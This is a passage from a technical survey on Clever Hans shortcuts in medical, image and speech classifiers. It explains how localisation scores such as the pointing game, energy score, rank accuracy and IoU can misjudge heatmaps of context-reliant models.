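Several teams tested how much of this information lies outside the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, put a black square over the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the archive it came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of archives, including pairs with the archive that supplied all the COVID-19 images. With the square still in place, they then trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from others, and drew the non-COVID-19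 test images from an archive the network had never seen. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The lowest value came from an archive of children's X-rays, which looked unlike the others.

Because these networks trained on covered images, the results show that the edges of an X-ray contain enough information to identify its source, but not that a network relies on the edges when the lungs are visible. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite a more directly relevant experiment, in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for COVID-19.

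Cropping X-rays to the lungs only partly removes the cues that reveal their source. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), a classifier identified the source of full X-rays with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and still reached 0.78 on the lungs alone. The paper also found that a model could recognise COVID-19 in databases it had not trained on, although less well, so the models were not learning the source alone. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* also found that networks could use source-specific cues after cropping. It suggests that hospitals may have used particular machines for COVID-19 patients, or X-rayed the sickest patients lying down. These practices can leave traces inside the lungs, and a heatmap that highlighted them would look medically sensible.

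*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy in predicting the type of brain tumour without any information about the tumour itself. The paper attributes this to the radiologists who chose which slices of each scan to include. Different types of tumour tend to grow in different places, so the level of a slice can indicate the type. The radiologists knew where the tumour was and unintentionally passed on a clue through their choice of slices, much as Hans's questioners did through their behaviour.

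Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network on the same collection, which contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients. It named the tumour type correctly for 93.63% of the slices, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the tumour in only 27.24% of them. For pituitary tumours, the figures were 94.87% and 7.13%. We would expect such results if the network used the surrounding anatomy, but Akter and colleagues point out that the results cannot establish this, and a Grad-CAM heatmap that missed the real evidence could produce the same figures.

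In sound recordings, the stretches in which nobody speaks are the equivalent of an image's background. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study of Alzheimer's disease in which a classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on the silent parts of the recordings. They tested five other collections of recordings that researchers use to develop medical speech tests. For each collection, they trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on only the silences. The table gives the F1 scores for one of the three sets of sound features they tried.

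| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Silence was as useful as speech in three of the collections and clearly less useful in the two on Parkinson's disease, though even there the result depended on the processing. When different features were used and background noise was filtered out, silence scored 0.87 on MDVR-KCL, compared with 0.73 for full recordings. The TORGO result rests on only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. Silences may also contain breathing, which dysarthria can affect. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have identified the cues, and they do not attribute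 all of the classifiers' performance to them.

### Whether scale has removed the problem

Most of the networks described so far are small by current standards. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network trained on varied data, and adapt it to a specific task. Many of these models learn without labels, for example by learning to produce similar descriptions for two altered versions of the same picture.

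Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, conclude from recent studies that neither larger models nor training without labels eliminates Clever Hans effects by itself. The studies found that these effects were widespread in such models and that performance dropped significantly after even mild changes in the data. Foundation models for pathology, which analyse images of tissue, also record which scanner and laboratory an image came from, and this can severely reduce the accuracy of diagnoses based on them.

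Training without labels can make this worse in one respect. A model trained this way learns general descriptions of images, with no labels to indicate which differences will matter later, so its descriptions may include the scanner as readily as the shape of the cells. If a hospital then trains a small classifier on these descriptions, and most of its cancer samples come from one scanner, the classifier can use the scanner as a cue.

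Broad training may still keep a classifier from relying on some cues, as pretraining on ImageNet perhaps did with the source tag. But a tag in a few hundred photographs is easier to outweigh than a scanner's effect on every image it produces.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can also learn to rely on context, because captions, like ordinary labels, do not mark where the object is. This is a reason to expect the problem in these models, but it does not show how common it is.

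Text-only models have similar faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94.0% of the time on its own test data and 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The messages contained author names and other header details that could be used to predict the answer. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 multiple-choice tests for large language models and found that simple word patterns predicted the right answers in several of them. Some language models did better on the questions that these patterns could answer, but the team did not consider this conclusive evidence that the models used the patterns.

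### When using context is an error

One view is that a classifier should recognise the object that the label names. A classifier that recognises a cow in a pasture but not on a beach has not learned what a cow looks like. On this view, context is at best a substitute for evidence from the object itself, and it fails in the unusual cases where a correct answer may matter most.

The opposing view is that a reliable correlation is evidence whether or not it comes from the object, so ignoring it makes a classifier worse. People also use context all the time. When biologists cannot identify an animal in a camera-trap picture, they often look at clearer pictures from the same sequence. Zech and colleagues note that doctors diagnose pneumonia using the patient's history and symptoms as well as the X-ray.

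Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks whether the cue will still go with the label where people use the model. When Beery and colleagues took the network's most confident answer from each sequence of pictures, the error fell from 19.06% to 17.7% at known sites and from 41.04% to 34.53% at new ones. Neighbouring pictures are therefore context that remains useful in a new place, unlike the scenery of a particular site. By the same criterion, water is good evidence of a boat in pictures from a harbour camera but poor evidence in a shipyard, and the horse tag is useless outside the archive that added it.

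A classifier's criterion has to work in the cases where someone needs the answer. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, and it might do well even at new hospitals, because hospitals everywhere use such tubes. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who still need a diagnosis, because they have not yet received a tube.

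Some cues remain predictive at new hospitals but give the doctor little new information. Patients who are too ill to leave their beds get X-rays from portable scanners, and they may really be more likely to have pneumonia. But the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed, and would count that fact twice by treating the classifier's answer as independent evidence from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues raise a related problem with a patient's sex, which networks can detect from X-rays at new hospitals as well as old ones. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex, a classifier could use this cue to pass a test on outside data without finding any sign of the disease.

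Whether relying on context is a fault can therefore depend on the classifier's purpose, even when the location stays the same. A network that recognises camera sites may work well for a park that never moves its cameras and wants to sort pictures of its usual animals. It would be poor at noticing a newly arrived species, because the background would count as evidence for the animals seen there before.

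## How localisation tests score a heatmap

The evidence in many of these cases depends on heatmaps, so researchers need to know which explanation methods to trust. Localisation tests score a heatmap by how well it matches the annotated object. The best known is the pointing game.

### The rules and purpose of the pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, together with a new method for computing heatmaps, which they called attention maps. The experimenter chooses a class that appears in the picture and computes the heatmap for that class, whatever the classifier itself would have predicted. If the heatmap's highest point lies on any annotated object of the class, or within 15 pixels of one, the experimenter counts a hit. Otherwise it is a miss. Each class then gets a score:

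accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

A picture of a dog on a sofa gives two rounds, one for the dog and one for the sofa. The final result is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Zhang and colleagues allowed the 15-pixel margin because one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The margin matters most for small objects. It expands a box of 30 by 30 pixels to 60 by 60, quadrupling its area.

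The game was meant to compare how selectively different maps find a named object in a crowded scene. Zhang and colleagues wanted to locate objects using classifiers that had learned only from labels, and they also used their maps to match phrases in captions to parts of photographs. The rules suit this comparison because they give the method the true label, so the game doesn't test the classifier's accuracy, and they don't require the map to cover the whole object.

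Zhang and colleagues listed a heatmap that peaked on the faucet as a failure to locate the sink. But when their heatmap for "father" mostly highlighted a child, they took this as a clue to what the classifier had learned.

### The centre baseline

Zhang and colleagues played the game on 4,952 test photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, using the boxes, and on 40,137 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 classes and an outline around each object. They also reported results for a difficult subset of each collection, in which the objects of the chosen class together cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

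For comparison, they included a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. It uses neither the classifier nor the image.

| Method and network | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| LRP, CNN-S | 68.1% | 41.3% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| LRP, GoogleNet | 72.8% | 50.2% | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Deconvolution, GoogleNet | 74.3% | 49.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
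| Gradient, GoogleNet | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| CAM, GoogleNet | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop, GoogleNet | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

CAM is the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The last row is the team's own method, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", leaving only what distinguishes elephants. It scored best for every network and collection they tried.

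The best method scores 85.1% on VOC, only 15.6 points above the baseline of always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.5%. The gap is almost 30 points on the difficult subset.

LRP on the smaller CNN-S network scored slightly below the centre baseline on VOC but beat it by about five points on COCO. The VOC result is therefore partly due to how often photographers put their subject in the middle. LRP also led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the source tag, so a method that scores low in the pointing game can still help show what a classifier relies on.

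Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, also found that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate. They made the game stricter by keeping the part of the heatmap that holds a chosen percentage of its total score and counting a hit only if all of that part lies inside the box. As the percentage approaches zero, only the highest point remains, and the test becomes the ordinary pointing game.

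### Scores that use more of the heatmap

The pointing game uses only one point of the heatmap, so two very different heatmaps can get the same result. Several later scores use the whole heatmap. In the formulas below, S_in and S_out are the total heatmap scores inside and outside the annotation, as in the outside-inside relevance ratio. The number of pixels inside the annotation is n_in, and the number in the whole image is N. The heatmap must have no negative values.

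Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed the energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM*. "Energy" here just means the total of the heatmap's values, and the score is the share of it that falls inside the box:

energy score = S_in / (S_in + S_out)

On 500 ImageNet photographs, their own method put 63.7% of its energy inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses the same fraction under the name relevance mass accuracy, with exact object outlines in place of boxes. It also defines relevance rank accuracy, which ignores how large the values are and uses only their order. If the annotation contains n_in pixels, the experimenter takes the n_in highest-scoring pixels of the heatmap and counts how many lie inside:

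rank accuracy = (number of the top n_in pixels that lie inside) / n_in

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) used rank accuracy in *Restricting the Flow* because they found that a few extreme pixels could dominate the energy score. On one of their two networks, plain gradient maps came first by energy but scored 0.259 by rank accuracy. That was the lowest rank accuracy of all the methods they tried on that network except a random map, which scored 0.167. The best method scored 0.620.

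Intersection over union, or IoU, measures overlap. The experimenter first turns the heatmap into a region H by keeping the pixels above a threshold, such as half the maximum value. If A is the annotated region, then

IoU = (number of pixels in both H and A) / (number of pixels in H or A or both)

The score is 1 when the two regions match exactly. Unlike the pointing game, it penalises a heatmap that highlights only the horse's head.

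The energy score depends heavily on the size of the annotation. A uniform heatmap, which has the same value everywhere, scores 0.8 if the object fills 80% of the picture and 0.03 if it fills 3%. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, therefore also report the lift, which divides the energy score by the annotation's share of the image:

lift = energy score / (n_in / N)

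A uniform heatmap always has a lift of 1. Their method's median energy score was 78.3% on PASCAL VOC photographs but only 4.8% on brain scans with small tumours. Its median lift was 1.71 on the photographs and 2.31 on the scans, so the heatmaps were more concentrated on the tumours, relative to target size.

### A worked example

Suppose an image is a four-by-four grid of cells, and the object fills the four cells in the middle. The table shows two heatmaps for this image, with the object's cells in bold.

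| Row | Sharp heatmap | Broad heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, **12**, **0**, 2 | 1, **3**, **3**, 5 |
| 3 | 0, **0**, **0**, 0 | 1, **3**, **3**, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The sharp heatmap has its highest value, 12, on the object, so it is a hit. The broad heatmap has its highest value, 5, just to the right of the object, which makes it a miss without a margin.

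In each heatmap, the values inside the object sum to 12. The values outside it sum to 8 in the sharp heatmap and 12 in the broad one, so their energy scores are 12/20 and 12/24. The object fills a quarter of the image, so dividing each score by 0.25 gives the lift.

For rank accuracy, we take the four cells with the highest values, because the object covers four cells. In the sharp heatmap these are the 12 and the three 2s, and only the 12 lies on the object. In the broad heatmap they are the 5 and any three of the 3s, all of which lie on the object.

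For IoU, we keep the cells with at least half the maximum value. This leaves one cell of the sharp heatmap, which covers a quarter of the object. It leaves five cells of the broad heatmap, four of which make up the whole object.

| Score | Sharp heatmap | Broad heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Energy score (relevance mass accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lift | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
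| IoU | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The sharp heatmap scores better on the first three measures, and the broad one on the last two. Lift always ranks two heatmaps of the same image in the same order as the energy score, because it divides both energy scores by the same number. It can change the comparison only between images or collections.

Published results show the same kind of disagreement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten methods, including two versions of their own, on 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The table shows five of these methods. The energy scores and lifts are medians.

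| Method | Pointing game | Energy score | Lift | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM (two layers) | 94.72% | 78.3% | 1.71 | 26.10% |
| HiResCAM | 91.36% | 73.0% | 1.63 | 34.81% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.01% | 71.2% | 1.53 | 37.75% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.22% | 64.5% | 1.40 | 42.75% |
| LayerCAM | 84.80% | 60.9% | 1.37 | 39.77% |

Ranking the methods by IoU almost reverses the order. The team attributes this to the size of the objects, whose boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average. A widely spread heatmap overlaps more of a large box than a compact heatmap does. For objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM had the highest IoU, but this also depended on the threshold, and it lost its lead when the team kept only pixels above 70% of the maximum.

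Zhang and colleagues had already seen such a reversal in 2016. They also tested how well a box drawn around the high values of each map matched the main object in ImageNet photographs. The contrastive version of their method, which had won the pointing game, drew a box with an IoU below 0.5 in 57.0% of cases, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

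A claim that one method "localises better" than another is therefore incomplete without the name of the score.

### Boxes, large objects and coarse heatmaps

These scores would contain some errors even if the classifier relied only on the object. Annotating objects with boxes is one source of error because, as Schulz and colleagues note, boxes can contain irrelevant areas, especially around objects that are not rectangular. A triangular sail fills only half of its box, so a heatmap that peaks on the sky in the other half still counts as a hit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outlines would give a more accurate test than the boxes they used. But outlines take longer to draw, and many collections have only boxes.

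Large objects make the tests too easy. If boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, a random point hits one about 44% of the time. Eigen-CAM, the weakest method in the 2012 VOC comparison, scored 55.54%, which is not far above chance. Large objects also limit the lift, because a heatmap entirely inside a box of that size has a lift of only 1/0.444, or about 2.25.

Researchers often respond by leaving out pictures with large objects, but their size limits differ. Wang and colleagues excluded objects that filled more than half of the image, while Schulz and colleagues kept only boxes that covered less than a third. Zhang and colleagues set the limit for their difficult subset at a quarter. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers use the same formula.

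Small objects cause a different problem for methods with coarse grids, such as Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out when the grid is too coarse for the pointing game. An object that covers a share ρ of the image occupies about

n = ρ × (number of cells in the grid)

cells. After smooth enlargement, the highest point lies at the centre of a cell, so the method can score a hit only if the object covers that centre. A small object can lie entirely between the centres. To be sure of covering one wherever it lies, the object must be at least two cells wide and two cells high, so it needs about four cells. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, that is 8% of the image.

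They tested this on scans of pituitary tumours, which cover 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.90 cells of the 8 by 8 grid in the classifier's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM hit the tumour in 1.3% of the scans, about as often as a random point would. Their own method hit it in 7.3% with the same grid and in 27.7% after they added a layer with 30 by 30 cells. The classifier and the scans were the same in both cases, so most of the misses with the coarse grid are not evidence of what the classifier relied on. A coarse grid may also partly explain the low hit rate that Akter and colleagues found for pituitary tumours with Grad-CAM.

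Resolution cannot explain every low score. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, occupied similar numbers of heatmap cells (2.47 and 2.98), yet Grad-CAM hit 9.4% of the gliomas and 46.9% of the meningiomas. The team suspects that for gliomas the classifier used changes in the surrounding tissue, outside the tumour outline.

A heatmap's score also depends on how researchers process the map beforehand. Many methods give each pixel three values, one for each colour channel, and the experimenter has to combine them into one. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tries ten ways of doing this and reports the best result for each method and score. Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps of three methods, including LRP. This slightly improved the scores because single pixels in these maps were noisy. Such choices are reasonable, but they mean that a score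 reflects both the method and the processing.

### Current use

Localisation scores are still a standard way to rank explanation methods, including those for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. *DAVE* (2026) compares its method with six others by the energy score in ImageNet boxes, alongside tests of faithfulness. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, uses the pointing game and the share of the heatmap inside the object relative to a uniform map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 explanation methods to eight networks and includes localisation among its criteria. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also compares methods by the share of energy inside ImageNet boxes.

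Some researchers use the scores to compare classifiers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses rank accuracy, among other scores, to judge whether larger models have better explanations. *CBM-Bench* (2026) applies the energy score to concept bottleneck models, which predict named features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a class.

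*CBM-Bench* also shows how much such a ranking can depend on the explanation method. It ranks six models by their energy scores under three methods and measures how well the rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.62 on one collection but only 0.16 and 0.10 on the other two, and some pairs of rankings were negatively related. Under all three methods, models could predict the features accurately and still have modest energy scores, especially where the annotated parts were small. But small annotations lower the energy score of any heatmap that is not perfectly concentrated, so the lift would be a fairer measure here.

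Two surveys separate localisation tests from tests of faithfulness. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the pointing game and box overlap as measures of alignment between heatmaps and annotated objects. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) group localisation tests with methods for checking whether explanations match what users expect.

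## Why a correct heatmap of a context-reliant classifier scores badly

Judging a heatmap by its localisation score assumes that the classifier used the annotated object. If the classifier used the context instead, a faithful heatmap gets a low score.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) notes that it is hard to find out which features a network really relies on, and calls it a natural assumption that a well-trained network recognises an object by the object's own features. Under that assumption, researchers only need to check whether the heatmap finds the object, which they can do with an annotation. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) points out that the assumption fails for a biased model, because a faithful heatmap of such a model should highlight the context that matters to the model.

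A localisation score therefore depends on where the classifier's evidence lies and whether the heatmap highlights it, both of which are unknown. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* considers each combination. If the classifier relies on the object, a faithful heatmap scores high and an unfaithful one scores low. If it relies on something people would not expect, a faithful heatmap scores low, and the score of an unfaithful one is uncertain.

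The paper demonstrates the problem on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, with a box drawn around each digit. Because the classifier is linear, a heatmap of each pixel's value times its weight accounts exactly for the score. At first, the heatmap's highest value lay inside the box for every digit, so the pointing game score was 100%. The experimenters then raised the weight of the top left pixel, by the same amount for all ten digits, until it contributed more than any other pixel. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the heatmaps were still exact, but the pointing game score fell to 0%.

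The weakness of this example is that the corner pixel raises all ten scores equally, so it never affects which digit the classifier chooses, whereas a source tag can decide the answer. A second demonstration in the same paper avoids this by using an untrained network, which classifies about 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. After invisible changes to the photographs, it classified 99.96% correctly. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps did not pick out the objects the way a trained network's did, and a localisation test would count that as an error by Grad-CAM. The paper does not prove that these heatmaps were faithful, but an untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so there is little reason to expect its evidence to lie on them.

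*A Unified Study* concludes that a mismatch between a heatmap and people's expectations should count against the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches.

### The expected score

A simplified calculation, not taken from the literature, shows how the two unknowns combine. Suppose that each image contains one decisive piece of evidence, which lies inside the annotation in a share r of the images. The heatmap's highest point lies on the evidence with probability a. If it misses the evidence, it lands inside the annotation with probability b. Assume that a and b are the same wherever the evidence lies.

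A hit can come about in two ways. The heatmap may find the evidence when the evidence lies inside the annotation, which has probability ar. Or it may miss the evidence and land inside the annotation by luck, which has probability (1 − a)b. Together:

expected score = ar + (1 − a)b

The table compares an accurate method with a much less accurate one, using b = 0.3 for both.

| Share of images with evidence in the annotation (r) | Accurate method (a = 0.9) | Less accurate method (a = 0.5) |
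|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.0 | 3% | 15% |

If the classifier always uses the object, the accurate method scores 93%. If it uses the object in only a fifth of the images, the same method scores 21%, and the less accurate method beats it with 25%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

expected score = b + a(r − b)

When r is above b, a more accurate method scores higher. When r equals b, accuracy makes no difference. When r is below b, a more accurate method scores lower, because it replaces lucky hits on the object with correct answers that the test counts as misses.

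Even a perfectly faithful method, with a = 1, scores only r. If the source tag was the Fisher vector classifier's decisive evidence in the 20% of horse photographs that carried it, such a method could score at most 80% on horses.

The chance b that a method's error lands on the object depends on the collection and on where the errors tend to fall. The centre baseline of Zhang and colleagues, which scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, is a rough guide. If a method's errors on PASCAL VOC tend to fall near the middle of the picture, b could be close to 0.7. Less accurate methods would then score higher in the pointing game for any classifier that used the object in fewer than about 70% of the photographs. Errors spread evenly over the picture would give a lower b, equal to the share of the picture that the objects cover.

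A single score also cannot distinguish a weak explanation method from a classifier that often relies on context. With b = 0.3, an accurate method (a = 0.9) scores 57% on a classifier that uses the object in 60% of the images. A much weaker method (a = 0.6) gets the same score on a classifier that uses the object in 75% of them. The first case calls for a better classifier and the second for a better explanation method.

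Assuming that b is the same everywhere is not quite realistic, because a heatmap that narrowly misses evidence on the object will often still land on the object. Suppose b is 0.6 for evidence inside the annotation and 0.2 for evidence outside it. At r = 0.2, the accurate method then scores 20.8% and the less accurate one 24%. As with a constant b, the less accurate method scores higher when r is low, but the crossing point moves to r = 1/3.

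Many classifiers also combine several pieces of evidence, as the horse classifier did with tags, hurdles and the horses themselves. Scores that use the whole heatmap take this into account, but they still assume that the evidence should lie on the object. In the earlier boat example, the heatmap values add up to 6 inside the boat's box and 12 outside, so the energy score is 6/18, or 33%. If this heatmap is faithful, a third of the classifier's evidence comes from inside the box, and a heatmap that placed all 18 units on the boat would score 100% while misrepresenting the classifier.

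### The case for localisation tests

Defenders of localisation tests can accept all this and reply that r is usually high. A large and varied training set includes boats in harbours, on trailers and in living rooms, so the boat itself is the most reliable evidence. Clever Hans predictors would then be exceptions, and a test that works for most classifiers would still be useful.

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) argue in *Ablation Path Saliency* that if existing methods score highly on localisation tests, the classifier must base its decisions largely on the real objects, so a useful new method should score about as well as the best existing ones. They also acknowledge that the misses may be the most informative cases.

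The formula partly supports this argument. The expected score is a weighted average of r and b, so it lies between them. If b is 0.3 and a method scores 85%, r must be at least 0.85. A high score therefore sets a minimum for how often the classifier used the object only if the method's b is known to be low. A method that highlights conspicuous objects whatever the classifier does has a high b, and could score 85% on a context-reliant classifier.

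The defence has a second part, which does not require r to be known. Most papers compare explanation methods on the same classifier and the same images, so r is the same for every method. If two methods also have the same b, the difference between their expected scores is

difference = (a₁ − a₂)(r − b)

As long as r is above b, the more accurate method scores higher. Zhang and colleagues' comparison on COCO may well meet these conditions. Their best method scored 53.8% with GoogleNet, almost twice the centre baseline. If b was close to that baseline for every method, r was at least 0.538, and the comparison ranked the more accurate methods higher. Sagemüller and Verdier also found the game useful for comparing settings of their own method, since it covers many more pictures than a person could inspect, but they regarded the best-scoring settings only as a reasonable starting point.

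So a localisation test can rank methods correctly on a classifier that mostly uses the object. The ranking becomes less reliable as r approaches b. At r = 0.35, the two methods in the table would score 34.5% and 32.5%. In a test on 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test could easily miss a large difference in the methods' accuracy.

A ranking of explanation methods can also be right overall but wrong for a particular class. Suppose a classifier recognises ten classes, with r = 0.9 for nine of them, r = 0.1 for boats, and b = 0.3 as before. The accurate method averages 76.8% over the ten classes and the less accurate one 56%. On boats, however, the accurate method scores 12% and the less accurate one 20%. Anyone who chose a method by its results on boats would choose the one less likely to reveal that the classifier relies on water.

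The condition that b is equal across methods may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose r is 0.6. A method that finds the evidence 90% of the time, and whose errors land on the object 20% of the time (b = 0.2), scores 56%. A method that finds the evidence 80% of the time, and whose errors land on the object half the time (b = 0.5), scores 58%. The less accurate method scores higher even though r is above b for both.

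Sagemüller and Verdier's results show how much the location of a heatmap's errors can affect its score. Their method looks for a sequence of masks that gradually replace the picture with a blurred version while preserving the classifier's answer for as long as possible. Smoothing the masks prevented some artefacts but tended to push the heatmap's highest point to the edge of the picture. On 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, one version of the method scored 52.4%, and 76.4% after they added a filter that suppressed values near the edges. The filter contains no information about the classifier. It may have revealed real evidence that false peaks at the edge had exceeded, but part of the gain probably came because photographers rarely place objects there.

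The best version of their method scored 49.3% on 1,000 COCO photographs, compared with 57.1% for Grad-CAM on the same network. They suggested that the extra misses might reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier rather than a fault in the method. The formula would rule this out if b were the same for both methods and close to their centre baseline of 26.0%, because a score of 57.1% would then require r to be at least 0.571, and the lower score would mean lower accuracy. The suggestion could still be right if Grad-CAM's errors land on objects more often, but the two scores alone don't show whether they do.

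The pointing game can also rank explanation methods differently from other kinds of test, even for the same classifier. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) modifies a method that covers random parts of the picture. The modified version was modestly better in every configuration when judged by how the prediction changed as pixels were removed or restored. In the pointing game, it improved only in configurations with large covered patches.

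When a study compares two classifiers, r can differ between them. Akter and colleagues trained a second network on their brain scans with an extra objective that encouraged the Grad-CAM heatmap of a flipped or cropped scan to match the flipped or cropped heatmap of the original. The training did not use the tumour outlines. The pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the energy score from 11.17% to 18.01%. The new network may have relied more on the tumours, which would raise r, or Grad-CAM may have described it more accurately, which would raise a. Three tests that altered the scans did not resolve this, because one favoured the new network, one favoured the old one and the third gave the same result for both. Akter and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with the annotation separately from evidence about what the model relies on.

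Researchers can also use localisation tests to examine the classifier, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the outside-inside relevance ratio. If they have independent grounds for trusting the heatmaps, a low localisation score suggests that the classifier relies on context. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose this for medical scans, where localisation scores over a whole collection might reveal a classifier that achieves high accuracy by relying on context.

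### Sinks, skis and fire hydrants

The 2016 paper that introduced the pointing game contains two probable examples of faithful heatmaps that count as misses. The heatmap for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and a heatmap for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet" because faucets often appear with sinks. But that is also a good reason for a network to learn to use faucets as evidence of sinks. The heatmaps may have correctly shown what the network relied on, even though they failed to locate the sink and the skis.

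Petsiuk and colleagues found the same two pairs four years later and interpreted them as real use of context. Their method, D-RISE, explains the boxes and labels that object detectors produce. It covers random parts of the picture, usually in 5,000 different ways, and runs the detector on each version. It then measures how closely the best-matching detection agrees with the original in position and label. A part of the picture scores highly if this agreement tends to be close when that part is visible.

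The team averaged the heatmaps for all the sinks that a detector had found in COCO photographs. The average heatmap had high values above the sink, outside its bounding box. The team realised only then that the annotators had not counted the faucet as part of the sink, and that the detector had learned to use it. In individual photographs, ski poles helped the detector find skis.

D-RISE measures how a model's output changes when parts of the picture are hidden, so these results make it more likely that the 2016 heatmaps were faithful too. They do not prove it, because Zhang and colleagues used a different network and did not report covering the faucet to see whether the score for "sink" fell. The test result also depends on what annotators count as part of the object, since the same heatmap would have been a hit if they had included the faucet in the sink.

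Petsiuk and colleagues then deliberately biased a detector, YOLOv3, by adding a coloured dot to every training picture with a fire hydrant or a stop sign. The dot was at an upper corner of the object's box; for hydrants, it was blue and exactly at the top left corner. When they tested the detector on pictures without dots, its average precision was 10.96% lower for hydrants and 12.69% lower for stop signs, relative to its previous level. The other classes were unaffected.

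They also moved the dot around in test pictures. When it was well away from the hydrant, the detector could report a second hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE heatmap for this false detection highlighted the dot. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the detector drew a narrower box, so it had also been using the dot to decide where the object began. In another picture, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. This result is less clear than the false detection, because the paper attributes the error to the dot in a caption but to the hydrant's bottle-shaped top in the main text.

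The average heatmap for hydrants had a conspicuous peak at the top left corner of the bounding box. That peak is correct, but a test based on outlines would usually count a heatmap's highest point there as a miss, because a hydrant does not fill the corner of its box. With boxes and the original 15-pixel margin, the same point would be a hit. The same detector and heatmap would therefore pass or fail depending on how people had drawn the annotation.

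The drop of about a tenth also shows that the detector still used the hydrants themselves. In a picture with a hydrant and a dot, a faithful heatmap should probably highlight both, and a small difference between the two peaks would decide whether it scored a hit in the pointing game. Petsiuk and colleagues did not publish a pointing game score for the biased detector. For an ordinary YOLOv3 detector, D-RISE scored 96.56% with boxes and 84.58% with outlines, well ahead of Grad-CAM and plain gradients. These scores make D-RISE look reliable, but they come from a detector that mostly used the objects.

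### Gliomas and meningiomas

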